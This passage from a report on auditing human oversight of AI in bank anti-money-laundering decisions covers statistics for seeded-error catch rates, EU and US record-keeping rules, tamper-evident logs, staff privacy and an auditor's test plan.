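Suppose the bank places 60 seeded errors in a month's queue and reviewers catch 21. The catch rate is 21 / 60 = 35%. Another 60 errors would probably give a somewhat different figure, so the bank needs a range. A common method is the Wilson interval. With *p* as the observed rate, *n* as the number of seeded errors and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

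[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 21 out of 60, this gives about 24% to 48%. The table shows how the range narrows as the bank collects more results.

| Seeded errors | Caught | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 | 35% | 18% to 57% |
| 60 | 21 | 35% | 24% to 48% |
| 240 | 84 | 35% | 29% to 41% |
| 720, or a year at 60 a month | 252 | 35% | 32% to 39% |

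The figures for one person are much less certain. Ten reviewers share the 60 errors, so each sees six. If Keller catches two, her true catch rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 70%. The bank can tell from one month's test whether the team is doing badly, but not whether Keller is.

The interval also accounts only for sampling error, not for seeded errors being easier or harder to catch than real ones. In this example, reviewers caught 35% of the seeded errors and only 20% of the AI's own, which suggests that the seeded ones were easier. Ghanem's ratio, the miss rate on the AI's own errors divided by the miss rate on seeded ones, is 80% / 65%, or about 1.2. But the ranges around both miss rates are wide, so the true ratio could well be 1.

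Seeding also changes the queue. The reviewers now see 180 wrong recommendations in 3,060 files, or 5.9% instead of 4%, and they know that some files are tests. Both changes may make them more careful, which is good for customers, but the measured rate could then be too optimistic for months without seeding. Staff will also start to recognise old test files and describe them to each other. Ghanem recommends protecting and rotating test sets, though his reason is that an attacker who learns them can prepare for them.

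### What the law requires firms to keep

No law covered here requires the whole decision record in the form above. The table shows which parts of it firms have to keep.

| Rule | What the firm keeps | How long |
|---|---|---|
| EU AML Regulation, Article 21(3) | Due diligence decisions, supporting documents and justifications, including for refusals and closures | No separate period in the article |
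| EU AML Regulation, Article 77 | Due diligence documents; every assessment of a possible suspicion, with the information considered and the result | Five years from the refusal, the one-off transaction or the end of the relationship |
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 26(6) | Automatic event logs of high-risk systems | At least six months; financial institutions keep them with the documentation that financial services law requires |
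| US rules on suspicious activity reports | A copy of each report and its supporting documents | Five years from filing |
| US guidance of October 2025 | Nothing on a decision not to report | Not applicable |

Under the European Union's AML Regulation, the bank must therefore keep its justification for refusing Maria, and a log entry with only a name and a time doesn't include that. The Regulation doesn't mention stored screens or locked first judgements, but Article 76(5) requires meaningful human intervention, and a bank without these records will have difficulty proving that there was any. After five years the bank must delete the personal data, unless another law lets it keep the data longer or an authority requires it to.

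Article 77 also covers assessments that end without a report. If an investigator examines Maria's payments and finds nothing suspicious, the bank has to keep a record of what the investigator considered and concluded. It's less clear whether this applies to the 7,000 alerts the invented bank's AI closes, because the bank could argue that nobody assessed a suspicion. But the article covers assessments of customers' transactions, whoever or whatever makes them, so a cautious bank would at least keep the data, the rule and the model version behind each closure.

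US guidance, by contrast, doesn't require firms to document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report. The NCUA (2025), which regulates credit unions, explains this in answers to common questions that US agencies issued together, and says a short statement will usually be enough for firms that choose to document the decision. FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, presents the answers as a way to free resources for work more useful to law enforcement. A US bank may therefore lawfully close an alert without a note, but it will then have little to show an auditor who asks whether a person closed it.

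From December 2027, the AI Act's logging duties will cover a bank's credit scoring but usually not its AML monitoring. The logs mainly record what the system did. Only the logs for remote biometric identification come close to a decision record, because they must identify the people who verified a match.

### Protecting the record

#### Against tampering

If Maria sues, someone at the bank might want to add a better reason to her file. The bank can prevent quiet changes with an append-only log, which accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone alter old ones. Article 77 similarly lets a firm store references to documents instead of copies only if the firm can produce the information immediately and nobody can modify it.

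A bank can also make changes to its records detectable. Software calculates a short code, called a hash, from the contents of each record and the previous record's hash. If someone changes Keller's reasons, the hashes of that record and every later one no longer match. An administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash, so the bank should regularly send the latest one to somebody outside its IT department, such as its auditor.

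A hash proves only that the record hasn't changed. If Keller entered a false reason on 13 April, the system will preserve it unchanged.

The bank also has to delete Maria's data eventually. It can keep the personal details outside the chain and add a random number to each record before calculating the hash. When the five years are over, it deletes the details and the random number. The remaining hash still connects the other records, but nobody can use it to test guesses about Maria.

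#### Without spying on staff

A record of which documents Keller opens, and for how long, is personal data about her. EU data protection law requires the bank to have a lawful basis for collecting it, tell her about the monitoring and collect only what it needs. In Germany, the works council also has a say before an employer introduces technology that can monitor staff.

The bank can limit how closely it monitors Keller and still keep the evidence it needs. It needs a record of which documents she opened and what she concluded, but not webcam footage or a log of every keystroke. It can keep the decision record for five years and delete detailed click data after a few months, unless there is a complaint. Managers can receive results for the team, while individual results go to Keller and whoever trains her.

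Scoring Keller with AI would raise the bank's original problem again, because the AI Act's high-risk rules and the GDPR's limits on automated decisions also protect employees. The AML Regulation also protects staff from retaliation and unfair treatment for helping to assess and report suspicions. The bank could break that rule by punishing Keller for finding "too many" suspicious customers.

#### Without revealing a suspicion

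Maria can ask for an explanation of the refusal and challenge it, but the bank must not tell her that it has reported her, or that it is or may be carrying out a money laundering analysis. The refusal and any assessment of suspicion therefore belong in separate, linked records with different access rights.

Every customer's file should have a locked section, even if it's empty. If only reported customers' files have one, any employee who sees the lock can guess what is in it. The bank also can't just black out passages in its only copy, because Article 77 forbids redacting the records that firms must keep. It has to store the full version and control who can open it.

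The ban on disclosure also restricts the tests, because it covers third parties, with exceptions for supervisors and some other firms. A bank should either check that an exception covers consultants before hiring them to re-review alerts, or use its own investigators.

### Does more documentation produce boilerplate?

The strongest practical objection to these records is that the extra writing will make reviewers think less. Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports* reports that a US Treasury under secretary acknowledged the industry's complaint about "increasingly onerous" documentation for decisions not to report. An investigator who has to write a page about every innocent payment has less time for the suspicious ones, and will soon start reusing standard text.

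The objection to long explanations is valid, but most of the decision record doesn't need them. Software can fill in seven of the ten fields in Maria's record. Keller supplies the other three: her first judgement, her final decision, and the facts for and against it. For a simple alert, this could take three clicks and one sentence. The bank can ask for more when it refuses a customer or closes an account, because a mistake there does more harm.

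If the sentences become identical anyway, requiring longer ones won't help. The bank would do better to drop the field from simple alerts and spend the time on blind re-review. Reviewers spend 50 hours a month on first judgements and reasons, which is enough time for 150 re-examinations of 20 minutes each.

Wu and colleagues object that audit trails and sign-off rules work only if reviewers are still able to use them, and people may lose that ability when AI does most of the work. Keller could complete every field honestly and still be unable to recognise a suspicious invoice, because she has never examined one without the AI's summary. More documentation can't reveal this, so the bank should also test its analysts on files without AI. Wu and colleagues also suggest collecting evidence from employees, because official records may miss AI tools that staff use without approval.

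### An auditor's test plan

An auditor can treat a bank's claim that people decide its cases as a hypothesis, and write down in advance which results would count against it. Ghanem does this for his own hypotheses about human oversight. If the bank chooses its thresholds after seeing the results, it will be tempted to choose ones it has already met.

| Test | What the auditor does | Result that counts against the claim |
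|---|---|---|
| Trace outcomes | Picks 60 refused customers from the list of everyone whose application ended, and looks for the person who decided | Any refusal without a person, or with one who acted after it took effect |
| Rebuild cases | Asks the bank to reproduce what reviewers saw in 25 decisions | The bank can't show what was on the screen |
| Try an override | Rejects the AI's advice on test files and follows them to the end | The outcome stays the same, or the file returns until someone agrees |
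| Check the reasons | Compares the stated reasons with the documents in 60 files | Reasons cite facts that aren't in the file, or only the AI's advice |
| Re-review blind | Has investigators judge 300 random cases and all the overrides | Even the top of the range for errors caught is below the agreed minimum |
| Seed errors | Places 60 errors and matched correct files in the queue | The same, or reviewers reject correct advice about as often as wrong advice |
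| Reverse the advice | Shows the same test files to different reviewers, with the AI's advice reversed for half of them | Decisions mostly change with the advice |

The auditor should start from the customers rather than the log of human decisions, because the log omits anyone whose application the software ended by itself.

The law doesn't set a minimum catch rate, so the bank has to choose one and defend it. Suppose it decides beforehand that reviewers should catch at least half of the seeded errors. With 21 of 60 caught, the whole interval of 24% to 48% is below that minimum, and the bank has failed. If reviewers had caught 27, the interval would be about 33% to 58%, and the bank would need more tests to draw a conclusion.

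These failures mean different things. If the auditor finds a refusal that no person decided, software decided it, even if results elsewhere are good. A low catch rate is more ambiguous, because a reviewer can study a file honestly, decide the case herself, and still make the same mistake as the AI. Reversing the AI's advice helps to show whether reviewers are following it or judging badly on their own. Suppose reviewers refuse 36 of 40 test customers when the AI advises refusal, and 8 of the same 40 when it advises acceptance. The files are identical, so the advice must have changed most of those decisions. If they instead refuse 24 and 22, the reviewers are judging the files themselves, and the bank can concentrate on helping them judge better.
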